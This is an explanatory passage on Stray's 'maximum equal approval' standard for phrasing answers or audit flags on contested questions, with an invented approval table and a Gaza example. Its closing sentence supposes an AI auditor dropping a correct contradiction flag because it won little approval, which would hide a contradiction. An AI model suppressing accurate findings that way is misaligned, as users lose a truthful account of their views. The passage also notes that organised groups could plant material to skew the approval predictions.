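Stray proposes testing answers on the people who disagree. Under his standard, **maximum equal approval**, a system should respond to a controversial question with the answer that as many people as possible on each side would say fairly includes their perspective, provided that the percentage is the same on every side. Respondents aren't asked whether they agree with the answer or would have written it that way. Stray presents the standard as a way to quantify Wikipedia's policy of writing from a neutral point of view.

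Here is how it might work for the flag about meat, with invented percentages:

| Wording of the flag | Approval among people who would keep A | Approval among people who would keep D |
|---|---|---|
| "Your principle about suffering means you should stop buying this meat." | 85% | 20% |
| "Your principle about suffering is too strict for everyday life." | 15% | 80% |
| "Some people might see a tension in your views on animals." | 40% | 40% |
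| "These four statements can't all be true. Giving up any one of them would remove the conflict." | 65% | 65% |

The last wording wins. Both sides also approve of the third equally, but less than they approve of the last, so the rule doesn't reward an auditor for being vague as long as a clearer wording satisfies both sides.

On some subjects, no wording will win much approval from either side. Stray tried the idea on the question of whether the war in Gaza was a genocide. He generated three answers with a small Llama model and guessed that the one listing arguments on both sides would come closest to equal approval, though he didn't run the survey. He suggests the best possible answer might get only 20% approval from each side, because people with strong views tend to see even careful reports as biased against them.

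Surveys for every flag would also be expensive, so Stray would train a model to predict the results, and its mistakes would affect which wording users saw. Someone also has to decide who the sides are, and he thinks it may be practical to consider only three to five groups. People whose views are too rare to be represented by one of these groups get no vote, and neither do the animals whose treatment is being argued about. An organised group could also plant material that makes its position look more common than it is.

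The method could help an auditor choose the wording of a flag, or check whether hunters and vegans both recognise a premise about fur as a fair reading of what someone said, but it can't show whether the flag is correct. If an auditor dropped a correct flag, such as "these four statements can't all be true", because only 30% of each side approved of it, the auditor would be hiding a contradiction.
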